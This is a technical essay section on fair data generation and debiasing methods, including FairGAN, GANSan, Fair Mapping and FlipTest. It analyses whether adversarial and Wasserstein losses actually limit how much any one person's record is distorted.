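Suppose four applicants have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the generator has to produce the target scores 3, 4, 5 and 6. It can assign these targets to the applicants in 24 ways.

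| Mapping | New scores of the four applicants | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains 2 points | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
| The order reverses | 6, 5, 4, 3 | 9 |
| Random matching | 3, 4, 5, 6 in any order | 6.5 on average |

The discriminator affects the generator only through the average of log(1 − D(G(x))) over the four applicants. Reordering the outputs reorders the terms of this average, so its value stays the same for any discriminator D. The loss is therefore the same for both mappings, even though the second puts the weakest applicant at the top. With 100 applicants who all have different scores, about 10^158 matchings have the same loss.

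This problem had already come up in research on image translation. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced CycleGAN, which learns to turn horses into zebras, or summer scenes into winter ones, from two unmatched sets of images. They point out that infinitely many mappings produce the same output distribution, and that a large enough network could map the input images to any random permutation of the target images. A discriminator alone therefore cannot guarantee that a particular input gets the intended output. Sattigeri and colleagues cite this as related work but note that, unlike CycleGAN, they have no sample from a target distribution to match. This makes their task harder because they have no examples of fair data for training the discriminator.

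Zhu and colleagues responded by adding a second network F that translates back, and a penalty on the difference between the original image x and its round trip F(G(x)). This cycle loss rules out mappings that lose information, such as sending every horse to the same zebra. It doesn't rule out the reversed scores, because F can recover every original score exactly by sending 6 back to 1, 5 to 2, 4 to 3 and 3 to 4.

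### How many mappings remain

In *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020) proved in general that if a pair of translation networks has zero loss, it still has zero loss after this change: the inputs are rearranged before translating, in a reversible way that leaves their distribution unchanged, and the rearrangement is undone after translating back. They also showed that any two zero-loss solutions differ by exactly one such rearrangement. Such rearrangements exist whenever part of the distribution is continuous or two separate values have the same probability, which is true of practically any set of personal records.

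One experiment tested whether networks learn the unwanted solutions by training a CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits. Both sets of images came from the same data set, so the natural solution was to leave every image unchanged. Instead, the network learned to permute the digits, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s. Every output was a digit, and translating it back recovered the original image, but the output showed a different digit from the input.

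In another experiment, Moriakov and colleagues trained a network to translate one type of brain scan into another, then compared its output with the mirror image of that output. The loss was 0.83 for the output and 1.01 for the mirror image, so it only slightly favoured the correct orientation. The output was much closer to the true scans, with a similarity score of 23.8 against 15.4 for the mirror image (higher is better). The researchers then added an identity loss, which penalises the distance between the output G(x) and the input x. At a weight of 10, the loss was 0.46 for the output and 2.31 for the mirror image, but the output's similarity score hardly improved, at 24.6.

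The identity loss directly penalizes individual distortion, using the sort of explicit mechanism that Sattigeri and colleagues thought a GAN could do without. But if the two distributions differ a lot, a heavy penalty prevents the translation, and a light one leaves many unwanted mappings nearly as good as the intended one.

In practice, networks often find sensible mappings, and Moriakov and colleagues suspect that the architecture has a major influence. The network that permuted the digits, for instance, lacked the shortcut connections that pass details of an input straight through to the output. A lender's generator might stay close to its inputs if its architecture favours small changes. But the architecture would then be what limits the distortion, and a different one might not limit it, even with an equally good discriminator.

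Researchers have since looked for extra information that would single out the intended mapping. One option is to match the distributions separately within labelled subgroups. Suppose the applicants with scores of 1 and 2 rent their homes and the other two own theirs, and that the target scores are 3 and 4 for renters and 5 and 6 for owners. Then only four of the 24 matchings remain. None has a mean squared change above 5, and the full reversal is impossible.

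The labels may not exist, however. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) prove in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* that a single correctly matched pair can be enough to identify the correct mapping. For example, when each person has only one score, a continuous, reversible mapping must either keep the order of the scores or reverse it, and only one mapping of each kind produces the right distribution. Knowing that the applicant with a 1 should get a 3 settles which of the two is correct. For records with many features, their theorem also requires that each input feature affect only some of the output features, in a pattern that allows its influence to be isolated. They find that up to ten pairs are usually enough for fairly large images.

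Even one matched pair of loan records is hard to obtain, because someone would have to know what a particular applicant's record would have been without discrimination. In image translation, by contrast, a person can match a handwritten 7 to a printed 7 by sight.

Replacing the GAN with a newer kind of generator does not remove the problem. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) shows the same mismatched content in translations by flow matching, which learns to move one distribution gradually into another. One of the mismatched examples comes from a variant based on optimal transport, which selects the mapping with the smallest total distance between matched items. That distance may not reflect content, because two images can have similar pixels but different content.

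### When no row stands for a person

The best defence of the Fairness GAN is that individual distortion is the wrong standard for it. *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) describes how hospitals, lending regulators and statistical agencies increasingly publish synthetic tables in place of their records. No row in such a table is attributed to a real person, so no row can misdescribe anyone. The rows need to be plausible and have the right overall statistics. Close resemblance to a real person's record would be a fault, because it could reveal that person's data.

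Sattigeri and colleagues aimed to produce a data set for release. They tested their classifiers on unaltered photos, so nobody's image had to pass through the generator before a decision. This avoids a risk in Calmon and colleagues' pipeline, where a bad edit to a new applicant's record can decide the application.

The defence that no row stands for a person justifies the method, but it gives up the claim that the discriminator limits individual distortion, because there is then none to limit. The defence also doesn't apply to a bank that needs a corrected record for each customer, because a plausible record can be entirely false about that customer. Even when the data are released as a table, a model trained on them will be applied to real people, and plausible training data do not ensure that it treats similar people alike.

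### Results on faces, soccer players and sketches

Sattigeri and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. Two used CelebA's 202,599 photos, with the label "attractive" as the favourable outcome and gender or skin tone as the protected attribute. They chose this outcome, despite its shortcomings, because it was the only human judgement of quality in the data. The third task used 1,501 photos of soccer players. The favourable outcome was receiving no more than 0.12 yellow and red cards per match, and the protected attribute was skin tone. Because this set was small, they also used CelebA's photos in training. The fourth task used quick sketches of power outlets from Britain and Canada, and the favourable outcome was being recognised as an outlet.

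For each task, they trained one classifier on real data and others on generated data, then tested them all on real images. On CelebA, with groups defined by gender, the version aimed at demographic parity reduced the reported parity gap from 0.0447 to 0.0263, but the overall error rate rose from 0.2023 to 0.2910.

This "parity gap" is the difference between the groups' error rates, though, and demographic parity concerns rates of favourable outcomes. The published figures are enough to calculate those rates. A group's error rate is the average of its false positive and false negative rates, weighted by the shares of unfavourable and favourable outcomes in its test data. For women in CelebA, 0.2196 = 0.4043(1 − p) + 0.1213p, where p is the share of favourable outcomes, so p is about 0.65. The classifier trained on real data therefore labelled 0.65 × 0.8787 + 0.35 × 0.4043, or about 71%, of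 the women attractive. The last column below was calculated in this way. Each cell shows the result of training on real data, then on generated data.

| Task | Overall error | Difference in error rates | Difference in favourable predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender | 0.20 → 0.29 | 0.045 → 0.026 | 0.50 → 0.39 |
| CelebA, skin tone | 0.19 → 0.34 | 0.015 → 0.014 | 0.21 → 0.19 |
| Soccer, skin tone | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.107 → 0.063 | 0.03 → 0.20 |
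| Sketches, country | 0.09 → 0.19 | 0.059 → 0.064 | 0.13 → 0.11–0.13 |

(The published sketch figures are slightly inconsistent, which is why the last cell gives a range.)

On CelebA by gender, demographic parity in the usual sense did improve. The share of men labelled attractive rose from 21% to 32% while the share of women stayed at 71%, leaving a gap of 39 points. On the soccer data, the difference in error rates fell but the gap in favourable predictions grew. The classifier trained on real photos slightly favoured dark-skinned players, while the one trained on generated photos favoured light-skinned players by 20 points. Dark-skinned players had the favourable outcome more often in the real data, 56% to 44%, so the fairness loss would produce this kind of reversal if it overcorrected. But the data set is tiny and both classifiers were wrong about half the time, so chance could also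 explain the reversal.

The equality-of-opportunity version measures the gap in false negative rates. It reduced that gap from 0.29 to 0.23 on CelebA by gender, from 0.12 to 0.09 by skin tone and from 0.05 to 0.02 on the sketches. On the soccer data the gap was already below 0.02 and stayed there.

Sattigeri and colleagues also averaged the generated images in each group. In the demographic parity version, the average man had fuller lips, a less defined jaw and bigger eyes. In the skin tone task, the groups' skin tones became more similar. After training for equality of opportunity, the average attractive face in the dark-skinned group was slightly lighter than the one in the light-skinned group. The realism discriminators allowed these changes because each face could still look like a real photo. If these had been edited pictures of particular people, the method would have changed their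 apparent race or gender.

These averages and error rates describe groups. The experiments do not measure the distance between original and altered images or test whether similar people receive similar outcomes, so no measurement supports the claim about individuals.

Sattigeri and colleagues mention individual fairness once when discussing their results, to explain the failure on the sketches. They suspect that better parity would have required distorting individual images too much, which the GAN implicitly forbids. But these sketches were generated from noise, so there were no originals to distort. Joint realism could explain the failure without referring to individuals, since it penalises pairs of sketches and outcomes that are rare in the real data. The average sketches did change noticeably, with British ones taking on some of the double socket typical of Canada and Canadian ones some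 of the single square socket typical of Britain.

### FairGAN's two discriminators

*FairGAN* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2018) presents a similar method for tables. Its generator also turns noise and a group label S into features and an outcome, using a decoder that can produce categories such as occupation. One discriminator compares real and generated records, including S. The other, an attribute adversary, predicts S from the generated features and outcome. A weight λ sets how much the second discriminator counts in training the generator.

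If both discriminators are as good as possible, training the generator amounts to minimising

JSD(real data, generated data) + λ · JSD(generated group A, generated group B),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only if they are identical. Both terms cannot be zero when the real groups differ, because a perfect copy of the data would copy the difference. The optimum is a compromise. If the lender's data consisted only of group and outcome, λ = 1 would reduce the 20-point gap to about 4 points, and no finite λ would close it completely. Because the adversary trains on generated records, its term is lowest when the groups match, so it has no incentive to reverse the gap.

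Xu, Yuan and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which shows how much a discriminator's inputs matter. They trained an ordinary GAN on features and outcomes without S, then assigned S to the generated records at random. The table gives their results on Adult, where the outcome is a high income and the protected attribute is gender. The last two columns show results for a linear classifier tested on real records.

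| Training data | Gap in the data | Gap in decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.199 | 0.178 | 84.7% |
| Ordinary GAN | 0.180 | 0.171 | 83.6% |
| GAN with random S | 0.003 | 0.158 | 83.4% |
| FairGAN | 0.041 | 0.046 | 82.2% |

When S is assigned at random, the generated table passes a parity test almost perfectly. However, the features still relate to income as before, so a classifier trained on the table treats real men and women nearly as unequally as one trained on the original data. FairGAN has to change the features as well, and a classifier trained on its data reflects those changes, but the results were unstable across five generated data sets. The gap of 0.046 had a standard deviation of 0.042. With decision trees, the average gap was 0.075 and the standard deviation 0.064.

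Gender also became harder to predict from the other features. The balanced error rate rose from 0.154 in the real data to 0.386 in the generated data, where random guessing would give 0.5. Xu, Yuan and colleagues measured this with a linear model, and a more flexible model might predict gender more accurately.

The FairGAN paper measured utility by comparing probabilities in the real and generated tables, and by the accuracy of the classifiers. The distance between the full distributions was 0.0208 for FairGAN and 0.0198 for the ordinary GAN. Neither distance depends on matching generated records to real people, and no such match exists because the generator starts from noise.

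### Fair data generators in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since moved beyond GANs, notably to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data step by step and can then turn pure noise into new records. Golob and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison, testing nine generators on Adult and COMPAS in 2,520 runs.

They extended a technique from DECAF, an earlier GAN that generates each column of a table from the columns that influence it in a causal diagram. To stop postcode from affecting loan decisions, for example, the generator keeps the postcode in the row but uses a randomly drawn one when it produces the decision. Demographic parity requires cutting every path from the protected attribute to the outcome. A milder version keeps the paths that run through a feature someone has judged legitimate, such as a job applicant's résumé.

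Golob and colleagues trained classifiers on the generated tables and measured the parity gap in the classifiers' decisions about real people, so a generator cannot score well just by producing a fairer population. The table shows how cutting every path affects results on the Adult dataset (an AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing).

| Type of generator | Parity gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Based on counts for pairs of columns | 0.21 → 0.10 | 0.79 → 0.64 |
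| Causal GANs | 0.16 → 0.02 | 0.77 → 0.54 |
| Causal diffusion models | 0.16 → 0.03 | 0.81 → 0.49 |

The diffusion models nearly eliminate the gap, but the resulting classifier predicts income no better than chance. With the milder cut, they have a gap of 0.04 and an AUC of 0.62. Averaged over all the generators and both data sets, AUC falls less, by about 0.07 with the milder cut and 0.15 with the full one.

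The study also recorded three other fairness measures, all of which compare groups. Only differential privacy, which six of the nine generators offer, applies to individuals. It limits how much any one person's record can influence the published table. This protects people from disclosure, but it doesn't limit how much a record may change or require similar people to get similar outcomes. Stronger privacy had little effect on group fairness. With the milder cut, the average gap stayed between 0.09 and 0.13 at every privacy level.

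The terms used in such evaluations can make them sound more focused on individuals than they are. *FairTabGen* (2025), a generator for health data, has a section on "counterfactual fairness", which normally means that a person's outcome would be the same if they belonged to another group. However, that section reports results for demographic parity and for fairness through unawareness, which concerns only the direct use of the protected attribute. The paper also tests "individual" fairness metrics, but "individual" seems to mean single rather than composite metrics, such as the difference in true positive rates. *FairCauseSyn* (2025), which uses a language model to help generate health data, evaluates its output with causal fairness metrics.

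*FairDiffuseVQVAE* (Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani, 2026) combines a discriminator with a diffusion model. The first stage learns to compress and rebuild real records, and a discriminator compares the rebuilt records to real ones. Distortion would be well defined here, because every rebuilt record has an original. To generate new data, however, the method starts from random codes, and a diffusion model refines the result for a chosen value of S.

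Choosing S with equal probability for each group does not ensure demographic parity, despite the claim that it does so "by construction". The lender's data already contain 100 applicants from each group, yet the approval gap is 20 points. The generated groups have equal outcomes only if the model produces similar records for both.

The measured results are better than you would expect from this argument. Across Adult, COMPAS and a bank marketing data set, the lower group's rate of favourable predictions averaged 70% of the higher group's, compared with 46% for real data and 48% for FairTabDDPM, an earlier fair diffusion model. But average AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.85 for FairTabDDPM, so some of the improvement may have come from classifiers that had learned less. The ratio also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.24 on the bank data.

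Nagesh and colleagues report the share of generated records that lie closer to a training record than to any record held back from training. A share near 0.5 suggests that the model has not memorised its training data. On COMPAS the share was 0.81, which they attribute to partial memorisation because the data set has only about 5,000 training records. This measure checks whether generated records are too close to those of people in the training data, whereas a distortion limit would keep each record close to that of one particular person.

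## Adding a penalty for change to adversarial training

A realism discriminator is not given the original record, so the obvious remedy is to add a term to the generator's loss that penalizes differences between each new record and its original. Aïvodji, Bidet and colleagues (2019) do this in *Adversarial training approach for local data debiasing* with a method called GANSan. They intend it for job applicants to run themselves, so that the employer receives only a profile from which race is hard to infer.

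### How GANSan works

GANSan trains two networks. The sanitizer receives a person's whole record, including S and the recorded outcome Y, plus some random noise. It returns an altered record in the same format, without S. The attribute adversary tries to predict S from the altered record. There is no realism discriminator. The sanitizer's loss is

α · (1/2 − BER) + (1 − α) · (distance between the original and altered records),

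where BER is the adversary's balanced error rate. The first term is zero when the adversary does no better than guessing, and the second is zero when nothing has changed. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. On the Adult data, the adversary trained on 50 batches of records for every batch the sanitizer received, so it could keep up as the sanitizer changed.

With this loss, the sanitizer turned every record into the same profile. Nobody can infer gender from a profile that everyone shares, so the first term was as low as it could go. The distance term didn't prevent this because an average distance can stay small when most people have the same values anyway. In Adult, 91% of records show no capital gains and 95% show no capital losses. Setting both fields to zero for everyone changes only 9% and 5% of these entries, all of them for people with unusual values. Aïvodji and colleagues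 found that the sanitizer always did this until they put both fields on a logarithmic scale.

Their main remedy was to give each field its own loss instead of adding the distances together. Training takes a separate step for each field in turn and another for hiding S. The network can no longer lower the total distance by allowing a large error in one field. But each field's loss is still an average over people, so the change protects each field overall but not each person's record.

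They also began to measure diversity, the average distance between pairs of altered records, which would be zero if all the altered records were identical. High diversity does not mean that each person's record stayed close to the original, since shuffling the altered records among people would leave diversity unchanged.

### Results on the Adult data

Even if a sanitizer prevents the adversary it trained against from predicting gender, other classifiers may still be able to. The researchers therefore trained three independent classifiers to predict gender from the altered records and reported the lowest BER among them. Fidelity is 1 when no record has changed.

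| Weight α | Lowest BER | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | at most 0.15 | 1 |
| 0.2 | at most 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 0.96 | about 0.45 | about 0.95 |
| 1 | close to 0.5 | about 0.88 |

Even with α at 0, fidelity only reached 0.982, because the network cannot copy records perfectly. Diversity fell by 3.6% at low values of α and by as much as 36% at other values.

A fidelity of 0.95 is hard to judge without knowing what a bad score would be. The GANSan results include an unexplained "baseline" fidelity of 0.852. Unaltered data would score 1, so this is probably the score of randomly scrambled data, which a later paper from the same group uses as its baseline. If so, the fidelity of 0.943 at α = 0.9875 is only about 60% of the way from the score of scrambled data to that of the original data.

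The researchers chose that value of α for their detailed tests. A classifier trained and tested on the altered data had a parity gap of 0.045, compared with 0.16 for the original data. The sanitizer changed the recorded income of 7.6% of people overall and 11.4% of women, which implies that it changed the income of about 5% of men.

These figures are close to the minimum possible. In the original data, 11% of women and 31% of men had high incomes. If the altered data have the same gap as the classifier's decisions, and the overall share of high incomes is unchanged, then at least 10% of women's outcomes and 6% of men's must differ from the original, or 7% of all outcomes.

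The features changed much more. When α was at least 0.98 but below 1, three quarters of the categorical fields had new values in 10% to 40% of records. For numerical fields, the researchers divided each change by the average of the old and new values, so changing an age from 30 to 50 counts as 0.5. At α = 0.9875, about 80% of records stayed below 0.5.

### The people whose records changed most

Aïvodji and colleagues printed a few individual records, which few papers in this field do. The table shows the record with the most damage in one test, and another from the same test with half as much.

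| Field | Most altered: before | After | Half as much: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 42 | 50 | 35 | 30 |
| Education | Doctorate | Bachelor's | High school | High school |
| Occupation | Professional | Clerical | Sales | Farming or fishing |
| Marital status | Divorced | Married | Never married | Never married |
| Race | Black | White | White | White |
| Native country | Jamaica | Peru | United States | United States |
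| Capital gain | unchanged | unchanged | about $4,800 | none |
| Income over $50,000 | unchanged | unchanged | yes | no |

Neither altered record describes the person it came from. The least altered record in that test belonged to a married white American man of 49 with a clerical job in the federal government. The altered version made him less than half a year older and shortened his working week by about an hour. On the researchers' damage scale, the most altered record scored about 130 times as high as his.

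In another test, the record that changed most belonged to a 29-year-old high school graduate from India who worked in transport. The altered record lists a doctorate, but its separate field for level of education has a value below high school graduation. A realism discriminator could learn to reject that combination, but GANSan doesn't have one.

These records are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit what a penalty averaged over records would produce. The typical man's record barely changed, while those of people with rarer combinations of features changed drastically. The researchers acknowledge that some profiles are damaged more than others, and leave for future work how the damage relates to a person's place in the distribution.

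### Four ways to use the altered records

A data holder can alter the training data, the records of new people, or both. Aïvodji and colleagues tested four combinations. The figures below are for Adult at α = 0.9875, with gradient boosting as the classifier.

| Scenario | Training data | Test data | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | original | original | 86% | 0.17 |
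| 1. Complete debiasing | altered features and outcomes | altered features and outcomes | 97% | 0.05 |
| 2. Partial debiasing | altered features, original outcomes | altered features, original outcomes | 91% | 0.05 |
| 3. Fair classifier | altered features and outcomes | original | 72% | 0.11 |
| 4. Local sanitization | original | altered features, original outcomes | 83% | 0.04 |

(The paper gives the original gap as 0.16 in its text and 0.17 in its table.)

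The 97% accuracy in the first scenario measures agreement with altered outcomes, which become easier to predict as profiles grow more alike. In the second scenario, with 91% accuracy, the altered features predict the original outcomes better than the original features do, which the researchers call somewhat surprising. This is probably because the sanitizer receives Y as an input, so the altered features can contain information about the outcome. A real applicant's outcome does not exist yet when the sanitizer runs, so the accuracies in the second and fourth scenarios may be too optimistic.

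In the third scenario, the classifier trains on altered records and then classifies people using their real ones. Its accuracy of 72% is lower than the 75% it would get by predicting a low income for everyone. FairGAN, whose records are entirely artificial, reached 82% in this setting with a gap of 0.05. Records altered by GANSan seem to have different patterns from real ones, so what a classifier learns from them does not transfer to real records.

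The German Credit data set has only 1,000 applicants, and 19% of them are in the protected group, people aged about 25 or younger. The researchers report a BER of 0.43 at a fidelity of 0.94, and a BER of 0.5 at a fidelity of 0.81. However, their table of test results shows a BER of only 0.32 for one of the three classifiers at the strongest setting.

The parity gaps are also inconsistent with strong protection. The paper says that complete debiasing reduces discrimination on this data set, as on Adult, but in its table the average gap rises at the highest α for all three classifiers in the first two scenarios, from 0.09–0.15 to 0.18–0.21. Standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.19 make these averages unreliable. But a gap of 0.21 is incompatible with a BER of 0.5, because guessing the group from the classifier's decision alone would give a BER of (1 − 0.21)/2, or about 0.40.

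### Fair Mapping

GANSan moves both groups to whatever intermediate distribution the training finds. Fair Mapping, the later method of Gambs and Ngueveu, instead moves the protected groups onto the privileged group's distribution, using a network that does not receive S. Its loss has four weighted terms:

λ_rec · L_rec − λ_c · L_class + λ_gan · L_critic + λ_d · L_protect.

| Term | What lowers the loss | Whose records it covers |
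|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Records stay as they were | Privileged group |
| Classification | A classifier trained on the original data takes the altered records for privileged ones | Protected groups |
| Critic | The altered records have the same distribution as the privileged group's | Protected groups |
| Protection | An attribute adversary cannot tell the groups apart | Everyone |

Without the reconstruction term, this network too tended to give everyone the same profile. But the term covers only the privileged group, whose records are supposed to stay the same. No term measures how far a protected person's record has moved from the original, and the main fidelity results also cover only the privileged group. Gambs and Ngueveu explain that nobody knows the correct privileged version of a protected person's record, so there is nothing to check the result against. They concede that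 small changes in the privileged group do not guarantee small changes elsewhere.

The reconstruction term does indirectly protect some people in the protected group. A network that does not receive S as input must give identical records the same output, so if a man's record is left unaltered, a woman with the same record keeps hers too. This also puts the terms in conflict. In the loan example with credit band as the only feature, leaving both strong and weak records in A unchanged leaves those in B unchanged too, so the gap remains. Gambs and Ngueveu argue that all four terms can reach their minimum together, which is impossible here.

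The next table shows their cross-validated results. "Lipton" is an artificial hiring data set with two features, hair length and work experience. Random guessing gives a BER of 0.5, or 0.75 when gender and race together define four groups.

| Data set | Original BER | BER, all records mapped | BER, privileged group keeps its originals | Fidelity, privileged group | Fidelity of scrambled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
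| Adult, gender | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.996 | 0.905 |
| Adult, gender and race | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.955 | 0.905 |
| German Credit, age | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.935 | 0.737 |
| Lipton, gender | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.998 | 0.654 |

When everyone's record passes through the network, group membership becomes harder to infer, though usually still far from impossible. But when the privileged group keeps its original records, membership becomes easier to infer than before on every data set except Lipton. On Adult, an adversary then infers gender correctly 96% of the time. The network evidently leaves traces in the records it alters, even though a classifier trained on the original data classified 69% of the altered women's records as men's.

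With gender and race combined, the average distance between two people in the protected groups also fell by about half, from 0.279 to 0.142, which means their records became much more alike.

### What a Wasserstein critic measures

Gambs and Ngueveu claim that Fair Mapping makes only the changes it needs to make, and they credit the critic, which comes from the Wasserstein GAN. Their argument rests on a theorem, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, that gives two ways to compute the earthmover distance between distributions P and Q:

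W₁(P, Q) = min E‖X − X′‖ = max (E_P[f] − E_Q[f]).

The minimum runs over all ways of pairing records from P with records from Q. The maximum runs over all functions f whose values at any two records differ by at most the distance between those records. A Wasserstein GAN's critic is a network that approximates the f that attains this maximum.

The minimum does describe the least possible movement, but in Fair Mapping that movement is between the privileged group (P) and the mapping network's output (Q). The theorem therefore pairs altered records with privileged ones, and the protected group's original records do not appear in it.

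Take the four applicants from the previous section again, with scores of 1 to 4, and let the target scores of 3 to 6 be the privileged group's. A perfect critic would give these readings:

| New scores of the four applicants | Critic's distance | Average movement | Largest movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6, 5, 4, 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
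| 6, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The critic's distance measures how far the output distribution still is from the target. It is largest when no scores have changed and falls to zero once the distributions match, regardless of which person receives which score. Like a realism discriminator, the critic does not distinguish between mappings that produce the same distribution.

Even a method that truly minimised the earthmover cost could produce the last row, which moves the weakest applicant by 5 points, because its average movement of 2 is the least possible. *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* (2022) notes that there may be more than one optimal map. Squaring the distances would rule out the map in the last row.

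*Neural Optimal Transport* (Korotin, Selikhanovych and Burnaev, 2022) states that Wasserstein GANs use the transport cost only as a loss for training the generator and do not learn a transport plan. *Generative Modeling with Optimal Transport Maps* (2021) also distinguishes methods that use the cost as a loss from the rarer ones that use the map itself as the generator.

One could defend the claim by arguing that a network might take a fairly direct route to the target if it starts by copying its input and then follows the critic in small steps. *Adversarial Computation of Optimal Transport Maps* (2019) reports that Wasserstein GANs tend to follow the shortest paths between distributions under the earthmover distance. But it adds that these paths are not unique, and it changes the GAN's objective to find the optimal map.

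Fair Mapping's own experiments also count against the claim. On German Credit, a Wasserstein GAN without the other three terms never reached a fidelity of 0.8 for the privileged group, whose records needed no changes. For comparison, scrambled data scored 0.737. That version had no term for preserving privileged records, and the critic evidently did not compensate for its absence.

### Charging for each person's movement

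A small addition to the loss makes the claim much closer to true. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, train a Wasserstein GAN to turn records from one group into records from another, with this loss for the generator G:

average of D(G(x)) + λ · average of c(x, G(x)).

Here D is the critic, with its sign set so that lower values mean a better match, and c(x, G(x)) is the penalty for changing a person's record from x to G(x), calculated as the squared sum of the changes across all features.

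They prove that when λ is above zero, the G with the lowest loss among those that reproduce the target group exactly is an exact optimal transport map. The first term of the loss is the same for all of these Gs, so they differ only in the movement penalty. When λ is zero, they all have the same loss, as in Fair Mapping.

FlipTest audits classifiers rather than repairing data, but it shows why the movement cost matters. It maps each woman to a male counterpart and checks whether the classifier treats the two differently. If a woman with no work experience were matched to a man with 20 years of it, a different decision would be weak evidence of discrimination.

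In one test, Black and colleagues used Chicago police data and a classifier they had deliberately biased by making it rely on past drug arrests. Of 3,683 Black people it rated high risk, 1,290 had white counterparts it rated low risk. The reverse happened to only four people.

In practice, G never reproduces the target exactly, so the theorem applies only approximately. The researchers compared the average movement cost of the GAN's maps with that of exact optimal maps for samples of 2,000 people:

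| Experiment | Exact map | GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Police data, all people | 2.04 | 1.64 |
| Police data, people who were truly low risk | 1.52 | 1.42 |
| Hiring data | 2.19 | 2.09 |
| Law students | 10.99 | 11.10 |

No map that reaches the target can change the records less than the optimal one, so the GAN's lower figures partly mean that it did not fully reach the target. They may also reflect a weakness of exact maps, which must match every person to someone in the sample and therefore depend on who is in it. When the researchers mapped a distribution to itself using repeated samples of 500, a given person's counterpart varied much more under the exact map than under the GAN. An unstable map can change someone's new record when other people join the data set.

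Korotin and colleagues also include the movement cost, but they reverse the order of the game. Their mapping network T solves the inner problem, minimising the average of c(x, T(x)) − f(T(x)) for the current critic f, and takes several training steps for each critic step. For some costs, every solution of this game is an optimal map, but for others the game can also have solutions that are not optimal maps.

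### Capping the average distortion

With a penalty, the user picks a weight and finds out afterwards how much the records changed. Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models*, let the user set the amount of change directly. Their encoder g makes S as hard as possible for an adversary to infer, subject to

E[d(g(X), X)] ≤ D,

where d is the distance between the old and new records and D is the cap. Neural networks cannot easily obey such a constraint during training, so the method adds the penalty

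ρ · (max{0, average distortion − D})²

and increases ρ as training goes on. The penalty is zero below the cap and grows steeply above it.

The researchers work out the best solution for a simple case in which features are normally distributed and the encoder can only add a constant and random noise. The solution adds the most noise to features whose averages differ most between the groups, relative to their spread, and may add none to the rest. Hiding S this way requires large changes to the data. In the transport example, credit scores have variance 1 and averages of 2 in A and 0 in B. Adding noise with an average squared change of 1 raises the lowest possible BER from 0.16 to 0.24, while moving both groups to their barycentre raises it to 0.50 with the same average squared change. Raising it to 0.45 with noise alone would take an average squared change of about 62. Noise also changes some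 applicants' scores much more than others. Even with an average squared change of 1, about one applicant in 20 moves by more than 2 points.

A neural encoder can do better. On the Adult dataset, Kairouz and colleagues reduced the accuracy of predicting gender from 85% to 66%, which is what guessing "male" for everyone in the test data would achieve, while the accuracy of predicting salary fell from 84.5% to about 82%. The parity gap was close to zero when salary accuracy was 79%. Predicting a low salary for everyone would be right about 75% of the time, so at 79% the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over that rule.

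Gambs and Ngueveu object that users may not know how to choose the cap, because the same number can mean different things on different data sets. The objection is fair, but a weight such as α = 0.9875 is even harder to interpret.

### Recent methods

*Minimax Data Sanitization with Distortion Constraint and Adversarial Inference* (2025) covers several adversaries, each with different background information. Its sanitizer maximises the smallest of their losses while keeping distortion below a threshold. Distortion is the error left after a trusted recipient reconstructs the data using its own background information. The published record could therefore differ greatly from the original, as long as the recipient can undo the change.

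*Distributed Deep Variational Approach for Privacy-preserving Data Release* (2026) releases encoded representations instead of readable records. It assumes that the adversary knows how the encoder works, and it tests each release by training a new classifier to infer the protected attribute. This test is stricter than relying on the adversary from training, and the Fair Mapping results show why it is needed.

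Other recent work limits change only for the data set as a whole. *CausalPre* (2025), a method that enforces a causal definition of fairness, defines "distortion" as the KL divergence between the original and processed data. On Adult, its divergence was more than 50% lower than that of one version of Capuchin, an earlier repair method, and more than 70% lower than that of another. Replacing each record with one drawn at random from the same data would also bring the divergence close to zero, so limiting it does not protect individual records from large changes.

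*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes FairWASP, which gives each record a whole-number weight instead of editing it. FairWASP chooses the weights so that the weighted data satisfy demographic parity and stay as close as possible to the original data in Wasserstein distance. The weights add up to the original number of records. No record becomes false, but some people may count twice and others not at all.

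### What each rule guarantees the worst-affected person

A penalty on average distortion does imply some limit. Leaving every record alone costs α · (1/2 − BER₀), where BER₀ is the adversary's error rate on the original data. The best sanitizer cannot have a higher loss than that, so its average distortion is at most

α/(1 − α) · (1/2 − BER₀).

This limit applies to GANSan's original single loss. On Adult, where BER₀ is about 0.15, the limit at α = 0.2 is 0.09 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible change. At α = 0.9875, the limit is about 28, so it excludes no possible change.

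A cap on the average distortion is firmer, but it still allows the distortion to be concentrated in a few people's records. If the average is at most D, no more than a fraction D/k of people can have a distortion of k or more, but one person among n could have a distortion of nD. The table applies these limits to the lender's 200 applicants, using a distance with no upper limit of its own.

| Rule | Most that one applicant's record could change |
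|---|---|
| Penalty with a high weight on hiding S | no useful limit |
| Average distortion at most 0.1 | 20 |
| Average squared distortion at most 0.1 | 4.5 |
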